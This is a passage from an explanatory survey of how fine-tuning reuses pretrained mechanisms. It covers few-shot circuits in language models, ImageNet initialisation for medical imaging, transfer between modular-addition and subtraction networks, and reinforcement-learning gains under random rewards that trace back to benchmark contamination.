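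If the demonstrations stay in the prompt, fine-tuning can act directly on the mechanisms the model uses for few-shot learning. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained only the weights that determine which tokens attention heads attend to. Their training signal rewarded heads that already attended to the demonstrations' labels for attending to the correct ones, and did not depend on the model's answers. With 512 training examples per dataset, this raised Llama 3 8B's average few-shot accuracy over eight datasets from 67 to 80 percent.

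### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning in the same model

The most direct evidence comes from studies that give one model a few-shot prompt, fine-tune a copy of it for the same task, and compare the two models internally. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They fine-tuned each model until its accuracy was close to its accuracy with five demonstrations, so accuracy can't explain any internal difference.

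The differences were large. With demonstrations, the early layers of Llama 3 8B sorted questions into clusters that closely matched their subjects (an agreement of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). The fine-tuned model had fewer and fuzzier clusters in those layers, but its later layers separated questions more sharply by answer, A to D. Some of the contrast may come from the prompts, since five demonstrations on one subject strongly indicate what the subject is. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) compared circuits and found that, on tasks with a hidden pattern, demonstrations changed the model's circuits more than fine-tuning did and also led to better answers.

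*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared models given the same examples either as demonstrations or as training data. The activity of the few-shot and fine-tuned models was fairly similar in the first and last layers but differed in the middle ones, where the researchers expected the model to process the demonstrations as a set. They then trained models to imitate the few-shot activity without seeing any demonstrations. On film reviews, with four examples, this brought Qwen3-4B to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent with demonstrations and 65 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. So a model can learn to produce something like its few-shot activity from the question alone, but ordinary fine-tuning did not teach it to do so.

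Mishra and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights in directions almost perpendicular to those of the imitation training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each update covered only a few directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random updates like these would also be nearly perpendicular. Their measurements show that the internal activity differs, but not which components cause the answers.

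Other results indicate that few-shot mechanisms survive fine-tuning. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned four language models on sequences of tasks and tracked the function vectors for other tasks. They conclude that the models got worse at those tasks mainly because they activated the wrong function, although the old functions were still there. Training that kept the function vectors stable reduced this decline.

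Few-shot and zero-shot performance could nevertheless move in opposite directions. After one of these sequences, Llama 2 13B's average score on four other tasks rose by 4.7 points without demonstrations and fell by 4.7 points with five. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) studies this trade-off by working out mathematically, in simplified transformers, how fine-tuning on a task changes the attention weights that few-shot learning relies on.

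Gao and Gao identified 189 heads in the original Qwen3-4B and tested whether the same heads had similar effects in the version that its developer had further trained to follow instructions. When the labels were arbitrary, the model did at least as well with only those heads as with all of its heads, and removing them reduced performance as much as removing every head. When the labels were meaningful words, those heads preserved 79 percent of the demonstrations' influence on the answer. This is good evidence of reuse, since the heads still perform their earlier function and few-shot performance depends on them. But the prompts still contained demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether a model fine-tuned to label sentences without demonstrations would use the same heads.

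Fine-tuning can also draw on pretrained knowledge that few-shot accuracy misses. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on invented facts about 256 subjects, comparable to a landmark's country or construction date. The models recalled the facts in the format they had trained on. But few-shot accuracy was close to zero when a prompt simply listed pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and the model had to infer which kind of fact to give next. After fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects, the models answered correctly about the other half, whose facts they could only have learned in pretraining.

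## ImageNet weights applied to medical images

Medical image collections are often small, so developers usually start a medical classifier from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It is not obvious why ImageNet weights should help, because most ImageNet photographs have one clear subject, whereas a doctor checking a retina for diabetic damage looks for small red dots. The weights may contain features that suit any image, such as edge detectors. Or they may just be on a good scale for training, in which case random weights on the same scale would work equally well.

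### Features or scale

Raghu and colleagues tested these explanations in 2019 on about 250,000 retinal photographs and 223,000 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC (called AUROC in the breast-ultrasound study), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. On the retinal images, it reached 0.964 from random weights and 0.967 from ImageNet weights. Much smaller convolutional networks came within about 0.01 of ResNet50's AUC and gained almost nothing from ImageNet weights.

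ImageNet weights did make training faster. To find out why, Raghu and colleagues tried random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights, a method Matsoukas and colleagues later adopted. These networks trained faster than networks with ordinary random weights. When trained on only 10,000 retinal images, they also reached an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.933 from ordinary random weights and 0.948 from ImageNet weights. Matching the mean and variance therefore produced about three-quarters of the AUC gain, although the paper gives no error margins.

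Learned features also helped, mainly in the lowest layers. When Raghu and colleagues copied the pretrained weights into ResNet50 a few layers at a time, the first layer sped up training the most. But training went just as well when they replaced that layer with Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction and can be generated from a formula, without ImageNet.

In 2020, *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* used the block-shuffling method described earlier to compare photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Smaller blocks reduced the accuracy advantage of pretrained weights for photographs and clip art, as expected if that advantage came from visual features that shuffling destroys. The advantage did not shrink for sketches, which look least like ImageNet photographs, so something else in the weights must have helped with them.

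The same study fine-tuned ResNet50 on chest X-rays and used CKA to compare its layers before and after. CKA measures how far two layers represent the same images as similar, from 0 for unrelated layers to 1 for equivalent ones. The first layer scored 0.62 and the last block of layers scored 0.05. Early ImageNet features had thus partly survived fine-tuning, but there was no clear evidence that they helped, as Raghu and colleagues had found small and inconsistent gains in AUC on the same X-ray collection.

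### Three starting points

In 2022, Matsoukas and colleagues extended the comparison to five medical datasets and four networks. ResNet50 and Inception were convolutional, while DeiT-S and Swin were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together, which a plain transformer such as DeiT-S has to learn from data.

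They trained each network from three starting points:

- **Full pretrained weights.** The network keeps the exact ImageNet weights, and so both their scale and any learned features.
- **Statistics only.** The network gets random weights with the pretrained mean and variance in each layer, as in the 2019 experiments.
- **Ordinary random weights.** A standard formula sets the scale of the weights from the size of each layer, without using ImageNet.

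The second result minus the third gives the contribution of the statistics. The first minus the second gives the contribution of the particular weight values, which Matsoukas and colleagues treat as evidence of feature reuse.

One of the datasets was PatchCamelyon, which contains 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, some with cancer and some without. The table gives the average AUC and standard deviation over five training runs.

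| | ResNet50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 0.948 ± 0.005 | 0.921 ± 0.002 |
| Statistics only | 0.959 ± 0.003 | 0.916 ± 0.005 |
| Full pretrained weights | 0.960 ± 0.006 | 0.962 ± 0.003 |
| Total gain from pretraining | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Contribution of statistics | 0.011 | −0.005 |
| Contribution of weight values | 0.001 | 0.046 |

A predictor that gave the two pretrained networks equal scores would be right about their performance, even though the networks benefited from pretraining for different reasons. Statistics alone reproduced 0.011 of ResNet50's 0.012 gain and none of DeiT-S's.

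If two sets of five runs have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/5). For the two pretrained networks, this is 0.003, which is larger than the 0.002 gap between their averages, so five runs of each give no reason to call either one better.

The claim about ResNet50 is less certain. Starting from the full pretrained weights scored only 0.001 higher than starting from their statistics alone, again with a standard error of 0.003, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.006 to 0.008. The learned values could therefore have supplied as much as two-thirds of the gain. For DeiT-S the same interval is about 0.040 to 0.052, far enough from ResNet50's that the difference between the networks is well supported, even though ResNet50's exact share is uncertain. All five runs began from the same published ImageNet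 weights, so the intervals don't cover the variation that repeating the pretraining might add.

The pretrained ResNet50 may still have relied on its ImageNet features. The statistics-only network is a separate network, and its result shows only that a ResNet50 can reach 0.959 without those features. Finding out whether the pretrained network used them would require disabling them after fine-tuning.

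### How typical the example is

Matsoukas and colleagues tested 20 pairings of network and dataset. In their published averages, ResNet50 on PatchCamelyon is the only pairing where the statistics account for more than half of the gain. Starting from statistics alone beat ordinary random weights in ten pairings, did worse in nine and tied in one. On photographs of skin lesions, ResNet50's average recall (the share of cases of each disease that it finds) was 0.664 with random weights, 0.795 with pretrained weights and 0.635 with statistics alone.

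The strong correlation they found between gains and evidence of feature reuse, mentioned earlier, depends partly on how they measured each. They measured the gain as *P*/*R* and the evidence of reuse as (*P* − *S*)/*P*, where *P*, *S* and *R* are the results from pretrained weights, statistics and random weights. Across the 20 pairings, the two have a correlation of about 0.94. Some of this agreement is automatic, because if the statistics made no difference, *S* would equal *R* and the second measure would be 1 − *R*/*P*, which always rises with *P*/*R*. The correlation is high largely because the statistics seldom helped much. This is still a real finding, and it corrects the impression left by the 2019 results, which came from convolutional networks and very large datasets.

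Matsoukas and colleagues found more direct evidence by using pretrained weights up to a certain depth and initializing the layers above it from only the statistics of the pretrained weights. DeiT-S improved sharply once its first few blocks had pretrained weights. Its early layers then attended to both nearby and distant patches, whereas with statistics alone they attended mostly across the whole image. The medical datasets were apparently too small for the network to learn local attention from them. This comes close to identifying local attention as a reused mechanism, but nobody disabled it in a fine-tuned network to see whether performance fell.

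The researchers also reset individual layers of fine-tuned networks to their starting weights, one at a time. Networks that had started from pretrained weights usually lost little performance, so the old weights could still do what the tuned model needed from that layer. But resetting a layer that does nothing useful would also cause little loss. That is a serious possibility for DeiT-S, because a version with only its first five blocks performed about as well as one with all twelve.

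### Gains without similar features

*Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against a link between gains and reuse. It fine-tuned ResNet50 on seven medical datasets, starting from ImageNet weights or from weights trained on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology scans. It then compared each layer's activity before and after fine-tuning using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds weighted combinations of units in the two networks whose activity rises and falls together over the same images, and the correlations are averaged. For every layer examined, datasets on which the layer stayed more similar did not show larger gains over starting from random weights.

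This conflicts with Matsoukas and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two groups measured different things. The measure based on statistics is the performance a network loses by starting without the learned values. The CCA score measures how similar a layer's activity is before and after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning turns an edge detector into a detector of cell boundaries. The first measure would be high if the network were much less accurate without the edge detector to start from. The CCA score would still be low, because the layer's activity changed. The CCA score can also be high when there are no learned features to reuse. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layer of ResNet50 changed little in training even when it started from random weights.

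Some disagreement remains. Matsoukas and colleagues also reported that pretrained weights changed less during fine-tuning where the gains from pretraining were largest. Dataset size could explain that pattern, since a network fine-tuned on more images both changes more and benefits less from pretraining. Juodelyte and colleagues used datasets of at most about 10,000 images each, so dataset size could have had less effect on their results.

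Their null result is also weak evidence. With seven datasets, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They also trained every network at the same low learning rate, a thirtieth of the rate Matsoukas and colleagues found best for random weights. On 10,000 PatchCamelyon images, ImageNet weights raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.929, eight times ResNet50's gain on the full dataset. Scarce data probably explains much of the difference. But if the low rate hurt the randomly initialized networks more on some datasets than on others, it would have made any relation between gain and similarity harder to detect.

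In another of their results, ResNet50 reached an AUC of 0.965 on knee scans after pretraining on ImageNet and 0.973 after pretraining on RadImageNet. Fine-tuning on these scans made the two networks' layers less alike, and the higher layers ended up about as different from each other as from those of a random network. Yet across the seven datasets, the two kinds of network became more alike in their outputs and made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Similar outputs therefore didn't indicate similar representations, though CCA can't establish that the networks used different mechanisms.

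Later work has been more cautious about similarity scores. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026), a study of medical segmentation, reports that higher CKA goes with larger gains from pretraining but does not treat this as direct proof of feature reuse. New evidence also shows that small weight changes can matter a great deal. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet models to generate medical images, then reset one block at a time to its ImageNet weights. Resetting the first block did by far the most damage, although its weights had changed less than those of deeper blocks.

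### Weight statistics in newer models

Georgiou and colleagues also repeated the comparison of starting points, using diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. They scored the models by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. A model that works directly on pixels scored 41.3 from random weights, 62.6 from statistics and 32.3 from full ImageNet weights. One that works on compressed images scored 19.1, 51.5 and 16.4, in the same order.

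In both models, starting with only the pretrained mean and variance worked much worse than an ordinary random start. This rules out scale as the source of the gain, but comparing against such a bad start can exaggerate the value of learned features. The second model's full pretrained weights beat its statistics-only weights by 35 points but ordinary random weights by less than 3, so the first difference overstates that value more than tenfold. Statistics-only weights are a fair control only when they train about as well as ordinary random ones, as they roughly did for DeiT-S on PatchCamelyon.

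Medical pretraining could not replace ImageNet either. A smaller model pretrained on about 530,000 radiology images and then fine-tuned on brain scans scored 36.7, worse than the 31.7 of one that went straight from ImageNet to brain scans. Better recognition of disease did not explain the gain from pretraining. On the radiology images, a linear classifier could identify diseases equally well from the internal activity of a pretrained model and of one trained from scratch, although their FIDs were 36.5 and 55.5. Across 12 models, FID instead correlated, with a magnitude of 0.85, with how much more alike neighbouring patches were than distant ones inside the network.

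The scale of pretrained weights can matter more in one part of a network than in another. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) found that pretraining convolutional networks on images with random labels, which they could only memorise, helped them learn new random labels. The researchers then kept only one type of pretrained weight at a time and shrank it back to its original scale. The final, fully connected layer had helped only because its weights had grown, but growth did not fully explain the help from the convolutional layers.

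Mean and variance are only the simplest statistics of a layer's weights. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) raises the possibility that pretrained networks are easy to train partly because of simple patterns of dependence between their weights, not only because of transferable knowledge. Drawing each weight independently destroys these patterns along with the features. Some of DeiT-S's 0.046 advantage could therefore come from patterns that make training easier without detecting anything in an image.

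### Pretraining without photographs

Researchers can also test what pretraining contributes by replacing the photographs with synthetic images. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, trained networks to classify fractals generated from formulas, and these networks outperformed ImageNet-pretrained ones on some tasks. In medicine, *FDIF* (2026) describes an earlier method that pretrains networks on simple geometric solids and segments 3D medical scans at least as well as some methods pretrained on unlabelled real data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) pretrained classifiers on 565,000 synthetic chest X-rays, which gave better results than ImageNet pretraining, or equal results with far fewer real X-rays.

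Such images still contain edges and shapes, so a network could learn ordinary visual features from them. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) removed even those by first training vision transformers to fill in missing symbols in sequences of nested brackets such as "([])<>", then training them on images as usual. Compared with starting from random weights, this brief warm-up raised accuracy from 77.5 to 79.2 percent on ImageNet and from 68.5 to 72.0 percent on CIFAR-100.

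To separate structure from scale, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer after the warm-up. This is a stricter control than matching the mean and variance, because it keeps every value and changes only its position. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 69.5 percent. The shuffled weights kept 1.0 of the 3.5 points gained, or 29 percent, and the rest depended on how the weights were arranged, although the paper describes the shuffle as losing nearly all of the benefit.

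Warm-up can arrange the weights in a way that helps later training even if no mechanism from the warm-up survives. The researchers suggest that the networks learned general procedures for handling nested structure, and warm-up on brackets in scrambled order did reduce accuracy to 67.2 percent. But they did not trace any procedure from the bracket task into the image classifier. Another method in their comparison, which copies a simple pattern seen in trained attention layers and uses no pretraining, reached 70.7 percent. Much of the gain is therefore available by writing a pattern directly into the weights.

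The benefit also came from different layers than Raghu and colleagues had found. Keeping only the last four layers from the warm-up gave 71.7 percent, while keeping only the first four gave 68.9. Someone who looked for reuse only in the early layers, where it tends to occur in networks pretrained on photographs, would have missed most of the effect.

How much the scale of the weights contributes also depends on the task. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used the same shuffling test on other transformers. Precise structure was generally crucial, but part of the benefit for language modelling and sorting came from the scale of the weights. *Procedural Core* (2026) tries to compress what models learn from procedural pretraining into a small set of weights that can be used to initialise many models.

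### Success through a correlated task

Even when learned features clearly help, they may not be the features a developer has in mind. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, studied this with two imaginary developers, Alice and Bob, and images that each show two digits side by side. Alice trains a network on the label of the left digit, and Bob then retrains only its output layer to name the right digit.

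The experimenters control how closely the tasks are related by a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the right digit matches the left, and otherwise it is random. The chance that both show a given digit, say 7, is β/10 + (1 − β)/100. Subtracting the 1/100 expected from independent digits gives a covariance of 9β/100. Each label has a variance of 9/100, so the correlation between "left is 7" and "right is 7" is β.

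Bob's accuracy rose steadily with β. When β is 1, the left digit always gives the right answer, so his model could score perfectly without reading the digit it is supposed to name. Its accuracy on these images can't show whether it has a general ability to read digits or is using Alice's ability to read the left one. Testing it on images with unrelated digits would distinguish the two.

When β was 0, nothing on Alice's side of the image could help Bob, and guessing would have given him 10 percent accuracy. He beat that with fully connected networks, which have separate weights for every pixel, and by more with a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to both halves of the image. When Mohamud and Brink set Alice's initial weights for Bob's half to zero, his accuracy stayed much the same, at about 49 percent when both digits were handwritten and 19 percent when both came from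 photographs of house numbers. They suggest that small random disturbances during training had left enough information about his digit for the new output layer to use.

They also estimated which pixels each network relied on, using integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its input pixels. When the two tasks were unrelated, Alice's convolutional network mostly ignored the right half of the image, which was irrelevant to her task. Bob's network used both halves, although only the right half could help with his task, so it was apparently still using Alice's features. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, because integrated gradients do not disable any part of the network, but it suggests that a model can keep using old features without benefiting from them.

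Results on natural photographs were similar. A network trained to tell dogs from cats could also separate camels or cattle from beds with high accuracy before any fine-tuning, but it did slightly worse than chance on coffee and coins, or coffee and bread. Mohamud and Brink suggest that dogs, camels and cattle tend to appear outdoors, and cats and beds indoors. If so, the network may have been reusing features of the background rather than features of the animals. They did not test this by changing the backgrounds, and the network would get a good transferability score on the original photographs whichever features it used.

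## Modular-addition networks moved to a new operation

In the image and language models discussed so far, researchers could rarely identify exactly which mechanism fine-tuning might reuse. Small networks trained on modular addition are easier to study because researchers have worked out how they compute their answers.

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Sager and colleagues mostly used the numbers 0 to 30, which wrap around at 31. They held out 40 percent of the 961 possible sums to test whether a network had learned to add or had only memorised the training sums. These networks usually memorise first. With ordinary training, they got every training sum right by about epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but took more than 1,200 epochs to reach 95 percent accuracy on the held-out sums.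 Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

### Adding with angles

The network learns to treat each number as an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/31, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. If *x* and *y* are the angles of *a* and *b*, the angle of their sum follows from two standard identities:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

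sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

Each possible answer *c* then gets a score of roughly

Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/31),

summed over the frequencies that the network uses. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. Breaking a calculation into waves of different frequencies is the basis of Fourier analysis, so researchers call this a Fourier algorithm.

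For example, 20 + 15 is 35, or 4 modulo 31. At frequency 1, each number is 360/31 = 11.6 degrees further round the circle than the one before. The angles of 20 and 15 are 232.3 and 174.2 degrees, which add up to 406.5 degrees, or 46.5 after a full turn. This is the angle of 4, so the answer 4 scores 1. Its neighbour 5 scores cos 11.6° = 0.98, so a small error could change the result. At frequency 5, the step from 4 to 5 is 58.1 degrees, and the answer 5 scores only 0.53. With both frequencies, 4 scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.51, which widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.49. The ordinary networks that Sager and colleagues trained needed about seven of the 15 possible frequencies to keep 95 percent of their accuracy.

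### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small transformers with perfect accuracy could add in two different ways. One is the method described above, which the paper calls the Clock. The other, the Pizza, averages the two numbers' points on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the sum from the slice of the circle the midpoint falls in.

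The Pizza has trouble when two numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 should give 8 and 2 + 8 should give 10, but the midpoint of each pair is the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One Pizza network got 33 percent of sums right with a single circle and 91 percent with three. Networks were more likely to learn the Clock with stronger attention and the Pizza with wider layers.

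Later work disputes that Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract procedure in different ways. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden layers of hundreds of networks and reports that the supposed Clock and Pizza designs arrange numbers in nearly the same way. The two methods are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023 that equally accurate networks can use different mechanisms. This dispute matters less for the comparison by Sager and colleagues, who kept the algorithm the same and changed how many neurons carried it out.

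### One algorithm on 154 or 254 neurons

Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. In ordinary training, the gradient moves a neuron's weights in the direction that reduces the network's error, and weight decay shrinks them towards zero. If a neuron's gradient is small, weight decay has the larger effect, and the weights shrink until the neuron contributes little to the output.

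An alternative, credit equalization, rescales each neuron's gradient in the first hidden layer to the layer's average size while keeping its direction. Weight decay then no longer overwhelms the neurons whose gradients would have been small.

To measure how many neurons take part, let *a*ⱼ be the combined strength of neuron *j*'s outgoing connections. The effective number of neurons is

(Σ *a*ⱼ)² / Σ *a*ⱼ².

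This measure would be 128 if half of the 256 neurons had equal strength and the others had none. It was about 154 for the ordinary (concentrated) networks, which had a test accuracy of 0.998, and 254 for the equalized (distributed) networks, which had a test accuracy of 0.976. The concentrated networks also had about 84 nearly unused neurons, with outgoing strength below a tenth of the layer's average, while the distributed networks had none.

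The evidence that both kinds of network run the same algorithm is good but incomplete. The Fourier formula, fitted to each network's scores, got every held-out sum right on its own, but it explained only 57 percent of the variation in the concentrated networks' scores and 42 percent in the distributed networks' scores. In the concentrated networks, most of the remaining variation differed from one training run to the next, so there was little sign of a second shared algorithm.

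### Learning subtraction

The researchers next fine-tuned all the weights of these networks on subtraction modulo 31, using ordinary training for both kinds. They counted the epochs until accuracy on held-out problems reached 90 percent. Subtraction uses the same angles as addition but combines them differently:

cos(*x* − *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* + sin *x* sin *y*.

The concentrated networks took the 640 epochs mentioned earlier, averaged over ten runs, compared with 1,410 for new networks. The distributed networks took 1,540. Pretraining on addition therefore more than halved training time for the concentrated networks but didn't shorten it for the distributed ones. The distributed networks' extra 130 epochs over new networks have a standard error of about 72, so pretraining may not have slowed them.

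The small difference in accuracy on addition does not explain this result. Networks trained with partial equalization had an accuracy of 0.990, compared with 0.995 for the concentrated networks in the same experiment, yet they took 1,200 epochs to learn subtraction. In another test, the researchers trained two copies of each trained network further on addition, one with the ordinary rule and one with equalization. The equalized copies became distributed and later took 1,052 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 608 for the copies trained with the ordinary rule.

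Having features that are useful for subtraction is also not enough to give a network a head start on it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze networks trained on addition and trained a linear readout to predict *a* − *b* from their internal activity. The readout did better on networks that had grokked addition than on those that had not. Both networks compared here had grokked addition, but only one had a head start on subtraction.

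### How much the spare neurons explain

The concentrated networks lost much of their advantage when Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons before fine-tuning. They set all weights into and out of these neurons to zero, which also kept later training from reviving them. This removed 75 to 96 neurons per network and left accuracy on addition at 0.996. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on five new tasks, averaged over five runs. These runs are separate from the ten above, so the figures differ slightly.

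| New task (modulo 31) | Concentrated | Concentrated, spare neurons removed | Distributed | New network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* − *b* | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| *b* − *a* | 528 | 1,020 | 1,440 | 1,304 |
| *a* + *b* + 7 | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| *a* + *b*, answers relabelled | 560 | 452 | 464 | 1,308 |
| *a* × *b* | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

For *a* − *b*, the concentrated networks were 1,480 − 652 = 828 epochs faster than the distributed ones. Removing their spare neurons slowed the concentrated networks by 1,204 − 652 = 552 epochs. The spare neurons therefore account for 552/828, or about two thirds, of the difference. The same calculation for *b* − *a* gives 492/912, or 54 percent.

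These shares are rough because the 552-epoch slowdown varied between runs. Its standard deviation was 217 epochs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 280 to 820 epochs. Even if the 828-epoch difference were exact, the slowdown could account for anywhere from a third to nearly all of it.

Removing the spare neurons did not slow learning of *a* + *b* + 7 and, if anything, sped up learning of the relabelled sums. The slower learning of subtraction is therefore probably not just a general effect of making the network smaller. The spare neurons seem to matter when a task needs new combinations of the two numbers inside the network.

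Neurons may not have to be almost idle to be useful in this way. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the neurons' outgoing strengths during training on addition, so that half the neurons were about a tenth as strong as the rest. None of the neurons counted as nearly unused, but these networks learned subtraction in 740 epochs, compared with 1,480 for networks with almost equal strengths.

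### Tasks that need less change, or more

For *a* + *b* + 7, a network can compute *a* + *b* as before and shift the answer by seven places. For the relabelled sums, each answer has a new label from a fixed random list. Both tasks change only the readout, the final step that turns the inner calculation into an answer. The pretrained networks learned these tasks 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than new networks did, and the concentrated ones had no consistent advantage. The head start on these tasks probably comes from reusing the addition mechanism, but the researchers did not test this by disabling the mechanism after fine-tuning.

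With multiplication, by contrast, pretrained networks learned more slowly than new ones. In the main experiment, they took 1,800 to 2,020 epochs on average, depending on how strongly the researchers had equalized them, while new networks took 1,200. Sager and colleagues note that multiplication does not share addition's frequencies. The old features may therefore have slowed learning because training had to undo them. The concentrated networks' spare neurons did not help them beat the distributed networks, although removing those neurons slowed learning further.

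Earlier work suggests that the representation of the numbers causes much of this trouble. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) reused frozen parts of trained transformers on new operations. The embedding, the table that turns each number into a list of values, helped when moved between addition and subtraction, but addition's embedding hindered multiplication. When they instead reused the layers between the embedding and the readout, layers trained on addition sped up learning multiplication, but the network could not learn subtraction with them.

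This last failure is hard to interpret, because layers trained on subtraction also failed to relearn subtraction with a new embedding. A frozen part can fail even when its computation is right, because the new parts around it do not fit. A transferred embedding can help when the task stays the same. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) copied an embedding from a small network into a larger one and eliminated the usual delay before the larger network generalised on modular addition.

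### Concentration as a predictor

The effective number of neurons before fine-tuning would be a good predictor of how quickly these networks learn subtraction. The average time to learn subtraction rose with each increase in equalization. The concentrated networks also stayed about twice as fast when the researchers fine-tuned at a third or three times the usual learning rate.

But the forecast works largely because a concentrated network has free capacity, which is different from reusing the addition mechanism. The networks that learned subtraction fastest may have depended less on their old addition neurons than the slower ones did. They may also have reused part of the addition mechanism, such as its angles, and built the rest from spare neurons. Researchers would have to ablate the old addition neurons in the finished subtraction networks to distinguish these possibilities. Removing the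 spare neurons before the networks learn subtraction shows that having them speeds up learning, but not what they compute afterwards.

Language models may also be able to learn a task with components that contributed little to it before. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) studied how a Llama model with 1 billion parameters judges whether Indonesian text is positive or negative. The researchers found a circuit of about 63 of the model's 512 attention heads. Ablating it cut accuracy by 53 percent, compared with 14 percent for random heads outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on four related languages, such as Javanese. Updating only the circuit's heads worked well, but updating only heads outside it could also improve accuracy. The paper calls this capacity recruitment. The result shows that heads outside the circuit can learn the task when the circuit's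 heads are frozen, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would use them.

The subtraction result comes from tiny networks and a task with only 961 possible problems. It also concerns how quickly the networks learned, while most of the predictors discussed earlier are meant to forecast final accuracy. Both kinds of network eventually passed 90 percent on subtraction, so comparing their final accuracies might have shown little or no difference.

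Larger models may have fewer idle neurons to recruit, depending on how developers train them. Sager and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter language model with different forms of weight decay. When they added the decay to the gradient, as in their ordinary addition networks, 24 percent of the neurons in the MLP blocks ended up nearly unused. With AdamW, a widely used method that applies decay separately, 0.9 percent did. They did not fine-tune either version on a new task.

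## Mathematics gains from reinforcement learning on meaningless rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model without example answers. The model writes its own answers, and a program checks them. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run the model's code against tests, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe in *Checking the Checkers*. Training then makes answers that passed more likely and answers that failed less likely.

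In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 or 0. Its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one answer in four is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a coin toss decides the rewards, every answer's advantage is zero on average, so the model should learn nothing useful.

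*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can improve a model's accuracy in mathematics even when the rewards are random or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. Training raised its accuracy by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 21.4 points with random rewards, and 24.1 points with rewards only for answers that matched a wrong answer key. Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models of similar size, and sometimes made them worse.

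### Signs of memorised questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen had seen the benchmark in pretraining. They gave models the first 60 percent of each question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the questions and gave the right final answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated questions. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model completed any of the questions.

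In their 2026 study, discussed earlier as an example of retrieving stored answers, Yan and colleagues asked why the model had scored so low if it already knew the answers. They repeated the partial-prompt test before and after training on meaningless rewards, using questions the model first got wrong and later got right. Training made the model much better at completing these questions and answers on MATH-500, but made no clear difference on LiveMathBench. Llama and OLMo did badly throughout.

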